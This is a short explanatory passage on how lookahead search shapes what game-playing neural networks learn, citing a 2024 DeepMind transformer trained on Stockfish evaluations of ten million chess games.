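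The search also helped to form the representation. During training, the network learned to predict the moves that the program chose after looking ahead, so that it could later pick similar moves immediately. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly trained a transformer on Stockfish's evaluations of positions from ten million chess games. The transformer played fast chess online at about grandmaster level without looking ahead, but Stockfish had looked ahead to produce the evaluations it was trained on.
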